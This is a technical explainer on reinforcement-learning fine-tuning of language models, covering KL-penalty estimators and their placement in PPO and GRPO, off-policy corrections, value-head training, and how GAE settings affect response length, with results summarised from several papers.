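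Dymetman argues that a weak penalty leads to collapse because memorising one correct response is easy for a network, whereas matching the filtered model, which removes all wrong answers and keeps the right ones in proportion, requires coordinated changes at every token. He built a small example with three symbols and sequences of length three, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The reference model was right about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of last symbol depended only on the middle one, so it could not represent the filtered model.

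The trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences at a $\beta$ of 0.2, and on just one at 0.1. As $\beta$ fell further, the policy's entropy dropped to 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. Other policies of the same form were much closer to the filtered model, so the restriction on the policy did not force this result.

The policy collapsed even when Dymetman made it flexible enough to represent the filtered model exactly. When training started from the reference with a very small $\beta$, the policy moved quickly towards a single correct sequence before it could approach the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction, and an example with 27 possible sequences cannot establish how strongly it affects large language models.

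## Estimating the KL penalty, and where it is added

The formula for the optimum assumes that each update follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL. Training code estimates the divergence from sampled responses, and several common estimates lead to a different gradient. Training then moves towards a different target, even with the same reward and $\beta$.

### Why programs estimate the divergence

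The divergence between two policies is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2000}$ possible responses of 400 tokens, so no computer can evaluate the sum. It does, however, split into one term per token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

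For text the policy has already written, a program can compute each term exactly by summing over the vocabulary. This requires both models' probabilities for every possible next token at every position. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating these exact terms still ignores how each token affects the text after it. Most programs use only the two models' probabilities for the token the policy wrote.

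John Schulman described three such estimators in a blog post. With $u_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, they are

$$k_1 = -\log u_t, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u_t)^2, \qquad k_3 = u_t - 1 - \log u_t.$$

The estimator $k_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition of the divergence, so its average is exact, but individual values can be negative. The estimator $k_3$ adds $u_t - 1$ to $k_1$, which makes every value non-negative and usually reduces the noise. The added term averages zero because $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_\theta(a) = 1$. The average of $k_2$ is only approximately right, but it is close when the two policies are similar.

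A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show the difference:

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The true divergence is 0.51, and $k_3$ varies much less around it than $k_1$ does. Tang and Munos also found that $k_3$ had a smaller error than $k_1$ in a test with 100 possible outcomes. The error of $k_2$ was smaller than that of $k_1$ only for small samples. But an accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient.

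### In the reward or in the loss

RLHF with PPO places the penalty in the reward, as a fixed number, while GRPO places it in the loss. Let $k(y)$ be the sum of the token estimates over a response. Applying the product rule to its average gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

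The term with $\nabla_\theta k(y)$ describes how the estimate changes for responses already sampled, and the other term describes how the policy's probability of sampling each response changes. If the penalty is placed in the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first term, because it cannot pass through random sampling. Placing the penalty in the reward produces only the second. Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator.

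For $k_1$, the gradient in the loss is simply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, since the reference model is frozen. Its average is zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. $k_1$ in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. In the reward, $k_1$ has to produce the whole gradient of the reverse KL, and it does:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid s_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid s_s)}\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

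The inner sum starts at $t$ because a token cannot affect the text before it.

GRPO uses $k_3$ in the loss. Its gradient at one token is $(1-u_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. The 1 averages to zero, and the rest becomes an average over the reference model's next token:

$$-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

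This is the gradient of the forward KL for one token. The preceding text still comes from the policy, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would take it from the reference. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that the token gradients don't add up to the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

They also describe the penalty's effect as incidental. Multiplying the added part $u_t - 1$ by any constant $\lambda$ doesn't change the estimate's average, but in the loss it multiplies the penalty's strength by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimator is $k_1$ and the penalty disappears.

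### Two tokens compared

The coefficient in front of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ determines how strongly the penalty acts on a sampled token. A positive coefficient lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it. For the reverse KL of a single token, the correct coefficient is the log-ratio, $k_1$.

| Policy | Reference | k1 (correct coefficient) | k3 | Coefficient from k3 in loss |
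|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 6.70 | −9 |

When the policy makes a token more probable than the reference does, the coefficient from $k_3$ in the loss cannot exceed 1. If the reference probability in the upper row were 0.001, the log-ratio would rise to 6.21, but the coefficient would still be just below 1. When the policy makes a token less probable than the reference does, the size of the coefficient has no limit. Using $k_3$ in the loss therefore does relatively little to stop the policy from adopting tokens that are unlikely under the reference, but strongly discourages it from losing tokens that are likely under the reference. The coefficient and the log-ratio are nearly equal when the two probabilities are close.

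The coefficient of −9 has less effect than its size suggests if the samples come from the current policy, which generates this token only once in 100 times. Its average contribution is then −0.09, compared with −0.023 for the correct coefficient. The pull is rare but large, which makes the update noisy.

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference. When the policy gives a token probability 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.1, $k_1$ is negative and acts as a bonus that raises the token's probability back towards 0.1. $k_3$ is 6.70, a large penalty, so the update tends to lower the probability further. On average, $k_3$ in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the token-level forward KL gradient. Close to the reference, these two gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty has little effect. Further away, the forward KL gradient can dominate and drive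 the policy away from the reference.

### The case for k2

Although $k_2$ is the only estimator with a biased value, its gradient in the loss is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL for a single token. For this reason, *REINFORCE++* (2025) uses $k_2$ when the penalty is a separate loss term and $k_1$ when it is part of the reward.

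$k_2$ also avoids the exponential growth of $k_3$, which matters most when the estimator is applied to a whole response instead of one token. If a response's total log-ratio is −10, $k_2$ is 50 and $k_3$ is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that fill in text in an arbitrary order, for which the response is the natural unit. In a comparison on Sudoku puzzles, learning was stable with $k_2$ but not with $k_1$ or $k_3$.

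Using $k_2$ as a per-token loss still omits part of the sequence-level gradient. Suppose the policy starts an answer with a word that is also likely under the reference model, but continues in a style that is unlikely under it. The full gradient discourages the opening word because of the text that follows it. The token-level loss doesn't, because it compares only the word's probabilities under the two models.

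In small simulations by Tang and Munos, using $k_1$ in the loss let the divergence from the reference grow, because its gradient averages zero and moved the weights at random. Using $k_3$ reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, $k_3$ led to the optimum for a forward KL penalty, which leaves far more probability on wrong answers than the optimum for a reverse KL penalty.

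Tang and Munos also trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH. When they plotted training reward against the reverse KL, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct single-token gradient gave similar curves. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy diverged further from the reference for the same reward. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the KL penalty did not matter.

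The differences were much clearer when they trained the same small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from a large divergence. Training with $k_3$ in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and including the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

### Four configurations on mathematics

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. For each prompt, they sampled five responses of at most 1,024 tokens each and computed advantages with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The policy being trained generated the responses, so no update used old data.

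| Configuration | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Correct sequence-level reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in reward | Correct gradient minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable, but lower scores than k1 in reward |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1, and Qwen was unstable at a $\beta$ of 1. This configuration applies no penalty on average, so Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise it adds causes the instability.

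They evaluated the two stable configurations on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. For Qwen at a $\beta$ of 0.05, using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ in the loss gave an average relative gain of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. Both models therefore did better with $k_1$ in the reward, but only Qwen gained more outside the training domain than within it.

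The comparison uses the same $\beta$ throughout, but this does not make the penalties equally strong. $k_3$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference in forward KL, and a smaller $\beta$ gave better scores in both configurations. Part of the advantage of $k_1$ may therefore come from a looser constraint. This would also fit the result of Tang and Munos, who saw little difference between a correct gradient and $k_3$ when they compared runs at the same divergence. However, they measured training reward, which would not show an effect on other subjects.

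Shah and colleagues also added the penalty to both the reward and the loss, which restores the complete gradient for either estimator. After 150 steps with Qwen at a $\beta$ of 0.1, every configuration with a correct gradient outperformed $k_3$ in the loss, which further supports the importance of the gradient itself. Adding $k_1$ to the reward alone worked best on mathematics, and adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss worked best on the science questions.

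With the same task reward and $\beta$, Shah and colleagues also found that the policy's entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward than with $k_3$ in the loss, so its outputs were less varied. They measured this on MATH and the biology questions, and do not think it explains the difference in scores. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model that they trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code did best with no KL penalty, so their results don't show that RLVR needs one.

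### The penalty and group normalisation

Whether to add $k_1$ to the reward depends on how the program computes advantages. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that GRPO training with $k_1$ in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen 3 models tested.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and with the penalty in the reward this includes differences in the penalty. Suppose all the responses in a group are correct. Without a penalty their advantages are zero. With one, the rewards are $1 - \beta K_i$, where $K_i$ is the total log-ratio of response $i$, and the advantages become

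$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{-\beta\big(K_i - \operatorname{mean}(K)\big)}{\beta \operatorname{std}(K)} = -\frac{K_i - \operatorname{mean}(K)}{\operatorname{std}(K)}.$$

When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, the coefficient $\beta$ cancels out of the advantages, so even a tiny penalty produces advantages of ordinary size. The more prompts the policy always solves or never solves, the larger the share of the update that comes from the penalty alone.

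The remedy in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, called FRPO, normalises the task rewards first and then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of $k_1$ from the current token to the end of the response. The penalty therefore still includes the current token's effect on later tokens. The table gives pass@16 on AIME 2024.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty in loss | FRPO | Penalty in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
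| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.8% | 27.2% | 27.0% | Collapse |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 46.5% | 41.1% | Collapse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% | Collapse |

FRPO helped the largest model most and left it with higher entropy than the KL penalty in the loss did. The ordinary penalty in the loss worked better for the 4-billion-parameter model, so a more complete gradient did not reliably give a better model.

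### Responses from an older policy

The gradients so far assume that the current policy wrote the responses. After the first update from a batch this is no longer true, and the averages are over the wrong distribution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO corrects its reward term for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t$ but leaves the KL term uncorrected. They propose multiplying $k_3$ by the same ratio. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later open model, adopts this estimator:

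$$\hat{D}_t = \rho_t\, k_3 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\,\big(u_t - 1 - \log u_t\big).$$

The ratio corrects the gradient as well as the sampling. Because the optimiser differentiates both factors,

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho_t k_3) = \rho_t\,(k_3 + 1 - u_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \rho_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta,$$

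which is the correct log-ratio, weighted for the old samples. The troublesome $u_t$ has cancelled. This works even on the first update from a batch, when the ratio equals 1, because its derivative isn't zero. If the program treated the ratio as a constant, the penalty would remain a token-level forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists the same product as K3++ and shows that it corresponds to a loss already used in other policy gradient algorithms.

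The correction matters most for tokens that have recently become improbable. Suppose the old policy and the reference both gave a token a probability of 0.1, and the current policy gives it 0.01. The token still appears in a tenth of the old samples, each time with a coefficient of −9, so its average contribution is −0.9, ten times what it would be with fresh samples. The corrected coefficient is $0.1 \times (-2.30) = -0.23$, which gives an average of −0.023, the correct value for the reverse KL.

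DeepSeek's developers cite this situation as their reason for the change. They say that the weights from plain $k_3$ are unbounded, and that the resulting noise accumulates and makes training unstable. They introduced the correction alongside other stabilising measures, including a mask that excludes wrong responses the current policy has moved far from, so the model's performance doesn't show how much the correction contributed. They also found that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics may need little or no penalty.

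Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with a similar limitation. They trained Qwen models with a family of corrected objectives called RPG. With a context length of 8,000 tokens, the four versions scored between 47.0% and 52.6% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO. But RPG also updates its reference during training and uses a different clipping rule from GRPO. Among the fully differentiated versions, forward KL scored higher on AIME 2024 (59.4% against 45.4%) and reverse KL scored higher on AIME 2025 (52.6% against 47.0%).

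Multiplying by a token's own ratio doesn't correct for the old policy having also written the text before that token. A complete correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the response, but Shah and colleagues note that this product is too noisy for long responses. They therefore compared the four uncorrected configurations on old data, using asynchronous training. In this setup, one copy of the policy keeps generating responses while another learns, so the training data comes from an older version of the policy.

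They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a $\beta$ of 0.005. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, with $k_3$ in the reward and without a penalty. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at asynchrony level 10 were the same, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss on every evaluation. A penalty that is unnecessary with fresh data may therefore be useful when the data is old, even if its gradient is not exact.

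### Summing or averaging over tokens

A KL penalty in the reward is summed over the response's tokens, so once the policy has drifted from the reference, longer responses receive a larger penalty. If the correct responses A and B from the earlier example, with 100 and 200 tokens, have an average log-ratio of 0.01 per token, a $\beta$ of 0.05 reduces A's reward by 0.05 and B's by 0.10. The update then favours A, although the checking program scored both responses equally.

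This penalty comes from drift, not from length itself, because a token to which both models give the same probability adds nothing. At the exact optimum, equally rewarded answers have the same relative probabilities as under the reference model, whatever their lengths. During training, however, a change of style may affect every token, and the policy can then reduce the penalty by producing shorter answers.

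Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, argue that the sum also acts unevenly within a response. They divide reasoning into attempts at a solution and decisions to stop or try again. An attempt of several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the penalty, while they count a decision as one term, so they conclude that the penalty restrains attempts much more than decisions. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning improved the decisions more than the attempts, but this doesn't show that the penalty was the cause. A decision to try again also leads to another long attempt, and when the penalty is part of the reward, the penalty on that attempt counts against the decision too.

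Averaging the reward penalty over a response's tokens would stop it from growing directly with length, but the policy could then reduce the penalty by padding its answers. For example, if 100 tokens have a total log-ratio of 1, adding 100 tokens to which the policy and the reference model assign equal probability halves the average from 0.01 to 0.005.

In GRPO the average has neither effect, because the penalty is in the loss and the optimiser differentiates each token's term separately. Dividing by the response length weakens the penalty and the reward term on each token of a long response by the same factor, so their balance doesn't change. The penalty can still affect length by pulling the probability of the token that ends the response towards the reference model's. If the reference model usually writes short answers, this discourages longer ones, so GRPO's KL penalty is unlikely to cause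 responses to grow longer.

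## Value heads and the credit given to each token

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. PPO uses its value head to distinguish between tokens, giving more credit to a token that raises the predicted reward than to one that lowers it. Systematic errors in the predictions can also change the length of the responses.

### How a value head works

A language model's last layer turns the hidden state at each position, a vector $h_t$ of a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A value network replaces this layer with a linear layer that has a single output, $V(s_t) = w^\top h_t$. Researchers also call the value network the critic and the policy the actor.

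With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct value of a partial response is the probability that the policy will complete it successfully. Nobody knows this probability, so the program trains the critic on outcomes, using the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(V(s_t) - R)^2$. In the earlier example with four responses, the target is 1 at all 100 tokens of A and 0 at all 400 tokens of D. The average of the targets minimises the squared error, so the best prediction for a state from which the policy succeeds 30% of the time is 0.3. But the policy rarely writes the same long passage twice, so the critic has only one outcome to train on for most states and has to generalise from similar text.

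In RLHF, developers often start the critic from the reward model, which already has a single output. Others start from a language model and add a new head. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how a new head affects early training. For a prediction error $e_t = V(s_t) - R$, the gradient is $e_t h_t$ for the head's weights and $e_t w$ for the hidden state below it. The initial weights $w$ are small, so the head's gradient is much larger than the hidden state's. In a model with 35 billion parameters, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates.

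Training programs usually shrink the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, often 1, so a large gradient in the value head also reduces the update to the rest of the network. Shen, Cheng and colleagues made the initial weights smaller and raised the limit to 10. Smaller weights reduced the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45, but the final loss only from 0.24 to 0.21. Raising the limit reduced the share of shrunken updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, and the final loss was 0.20.

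### Generalised advantage estimation

The critic's predictions become advantages through their changes from one token to the next. Without a KL penalty in the reward, these changes, known as temporal-difference errors, are

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V(s_T).$$

The sum of the first $n$ errors from token $t$ onwards is $V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$, which estimates the token's advantage from the critic's predictions alone. The sum of all the errors from token $t$ onwards is $R - V(s_t)$, where $R$ is the actual reward. A short sum is only as accurate as the critic's predictions. The full sum is noisy because the reward also depends on every token the policy generates later.

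Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these sums. A sum of $n$ errors has the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, and the full sum has the remaining weight, $\lambda^{T-t}$. The average simplifies to

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l} = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1} V(s_{t+l}) - V(s_t).$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors do not bias the gradient. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of every token but the last is the change in the critic's prediction that the token causes. For values of $\lambda$ in between, later predictions replace part of the reward.

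The usual setting is 0.95. The table gives the weight with which the reward reaches a token directly.

| Tokens until the reward | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 1 |

With a $\lambda$ of 0.95, the first token of A receives about 0.6% of its reward directly, and the first token of D receives practically nothing. Their advantages depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens. Many programs also train the critic towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$ instead of $R$. The critic then learns mostly from its own predictions for later tokens, so information about the reward is slow to reach the beginning of a long response.

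### The collapse in output length

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trace the value of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is very noisy. They tested it on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty, and the critic started from a reward model. From the beginning of training, responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell.

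The checking program did not appear to favour short answers, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages, which were most positive for tokens near the beginning of a response. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a low score. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts increasingly high values as the response proceeds, even when the reasoning makes no progress. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token, GAE with a $\lambda$ of 0.95 adds about $0.001/(1-0.95) = 0.02$ to the advantage of an early token. It adds less near the end because fewer tokens follow.

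Yuan and colleagues infer that this bias favours early tokens over later reasoning and so shortens the responses. Their inference is informal, but an experiment supports it. Before starting reinforcement learning, they froze the policy and trained the critic on the outcomes of the policy's responses. After this value pretraining, output length no longer collapsed. The reward was the same with and without the pretraining, so the collapse came from the critic.

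After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits when pretraining continues too long.

The second remedy uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the actor. The critic's targets use a $\lambda$ of 1, so the reward reaches every token at full strength. The actor's advantages use a smaller $\lambda$ to limit noise. VC-PPO combines the two remedies. The table gives accuracy on AIME with a context of 8,000 tokens.

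| Method | λ for the actor | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$. This matches the last row, so they apparently set both values to 1. The result measures how much a noisier policy update lowers the score, not the effect of training the critic with a $\lambda$ of 0.95.

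They also claim that any value function can be used for the policy update without adding bias. Their derivation shows this only for the baseline term, $V(s_t)$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the predictions for later states bias the gradient. In the runs in the table, a $\lambda$ of 0.99, which adds some bias but reduces noise, gave much better results than an unbiased estimate.

### Adapting λ to the length of the response

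With a fixed $\lambda$, the reward directly affects about the same number of tokens at the end of every response, whether it is 100 or 10,000 tokens long. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, a later recipe from the same group at ByteDance, make $\lambda$ depend on the response length $T$:

$$\lambda_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \ldots$ then sum to $\alpha T$, which is proportional to the length of the response.

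The reward's weight at the first token is still only about $(1 - 1/(\alpha T))^T \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length of the response. For an $\alpha$ of 0.05, this is about 2 in a billion, and the reward acts directly on roughly the last 5% of the response. Shen, Cheng and colleagues use the same formula with an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which raises the weight at the first token to about 0.51, so their version relies much less on the critic.

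*VAPO* combines this change with value pretraining, separate values of $\lambda$ and four changes unrelated to the critic. The experiments started from Qwen2.5-32B, with components removed one at a time. Scores are average accuracies on AIME 2024.

| Configuration | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| Full recipe | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate values of λ | 33% |
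| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |

Removing any one of the other four components lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The three critic-related changes were therefore the most important in this recipe, and value pretraining mattered most. Without it, training collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO, where the model stopped reasoning and answered directly. The full recipe scored 60% to 61% in three runs, compared with 50% for DAPO, which has no critic.

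### Longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones

A critic can also make responses longer. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO with a $\lambda$ below 1 lengthens responses when rewards are negative and shortens them when rewards are positive. They begin with the average advantage over a response. The error $\delta_k$ contributes to the advantages of all tokens up to $k$, so

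$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k \delta_k, \qquad w_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\lambda^j = \frac{1-\lambda^k}{1-\lambda}.$$

The weight $w_k$ never exceeds $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 for a $\lambda$ of 0.95. If the last error, $R - V(s_T)$, dominates and the response is long, the average loss is approximately

$$L \approx -\frac{R - V(s_T)}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

For a wrong answer with $R - V(s_T) = -0.5$, this loss is 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000. For a correct answer with a difference of +0.5, the loss is −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000. Since the optimiser minimises the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long wrong answers and short correct ones.

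The argument assumes that the program averages the loss within each response, that the critic's predictions change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ per token, and that $R - V(s_T)$ has the same sign as $R$. The second assumption is demanding because the errors before the last one can contribute up to $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, which does not shrink as the response grows. If $R - V(s_T)$ is 0.5 and the response has 1,000 tokens, these errors can outweigh the last one once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.0005. A useful critic would often change its prediction by more than that when the policy makes a mistake or finds the solution.

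A further weakness is that the argument compares loss values across responses of different lengths, whereas the optimiser follows a gradient that treats the advantages as fixed numbers. The same conclusion does follow from the gradient if the critic predicts a constant $v$ everywhere. GAE then gives

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - v).$$

This has the same effect as discounting $R - v$ for each token of delay. If $R - v$ is −0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token has an advantage of −0.30 if the response ends 10 tokens later, and −0.04 if it ends 50 tokens later. The update therefore favours finishing later when $R - v$ is negative and earlier when it is positive. This happens even without averaging within responses, but not when $\lambda$ is 1 or when the critic predicts the reward correctly.

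On a problem that the policy never solves, an accurate critic would predict the negative reward and every advantage would be zero. The pressure towards longer answers therefore depends on the critic's predictions still being too high. Fatemi and colleagues argue that they normally are, because they start near zero and a penalty on changes to the critic keeps them from falling to the negative reward.

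Their most direct experiment used four problems from OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems. They chose problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed to solve even with many attempts, so the reward was always −0.5. PPO still made the responses longer, and the loss fell as length increased. Since the reward was constant, it cannot have favoured longer answers. However, the correlation between loss and length does not establish the proposed mechanism, because the loss formula implies this correlation regardless of why the responses get longer.

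On the same problems, however, GRPO's advantages were all zero, which left only the KL penalty, and the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that shorter responses receive a smaller penalty, but their loss averages over the response, so the penalty need not grow with length.

The evidence for shorter correct answers is weaker. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with average initial success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Accuracy rose and responses got shorter on every set, with both PPO and GRPO. Because GRPO has no critic, GAE cannot be the only cause. The reward may also have favoured short answers indirectly, because before training the 1.5B model's correct answers to AIME problems averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. This difference partly reflects which problems the model could solve.

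Another experiment used PPO to train two models on eight problems from MATH. Across four tests, the 1.5B model's average response length fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Its accuracy rose only on MMLU's science and engineering questions, and fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics tests. The 7B model's responses also became shorter, and its accuracy followed a similar pattern.

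Fatemi and colleagues advise against a $\lambda$ of 1 because their bound on the error grows with response length. The bound is very loose at this setting because the critic's errors largely cancel. The advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic contributes only its error at position $t$. Yuan and colleagues did find that a $\lambda$ of 1 was worse for the actor, but they used it successfully for the critic.

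The two sets of experiments also found opposite effects on length, because the critics were wrong in different ways. Yuan and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and used a $\lambda$ of 0.95, so by the argument of Fatemi and colleagues, responses should have become longer on problems that the policy usually fails. They became shorter instead. The critic that Yuan and colleagues used came from a reward model, and its predictions rose along the response, whereas the critic that Fatemi and colleagues describe starts training with predictions near zero at every token.

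### Checking critics against sampled continuations

These failures helped make critic-free methods popular. A critic also uses memory, which *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) gives as a reason for using REINFORCE instead of PPO. The usual argument for keeping the critic is that a group's average reward does not show which steps within a response were good and which were bad.

Researchers can test whether a critic distinguishes them by comparing its values with Monte Carlo estimates, which they get by having the policy complete a partial response many times and counting the successes. This takes a lot of compute, but the estimate approaches the true value as the number of completions grows. *VinePPO* (2024) used this method to examine PPO's value network on mathematical reasoning, and found that the network often gave wrong values and was barely better than chance at ranking candidate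 steps. Replacing the network with Monte Carlo estimates during training gave better results than PPO on several tasks, which suggests that token-level credit is useful when it is accurate.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked critics during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model in *TPPO*. They took nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations at each point to estimate its value. They compared whether the estimate and the critic's prediction moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. PPO's critic agreed with the estimates 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is no better than guessing. When the policy falsely claimed in one response that an equation had only one solution, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

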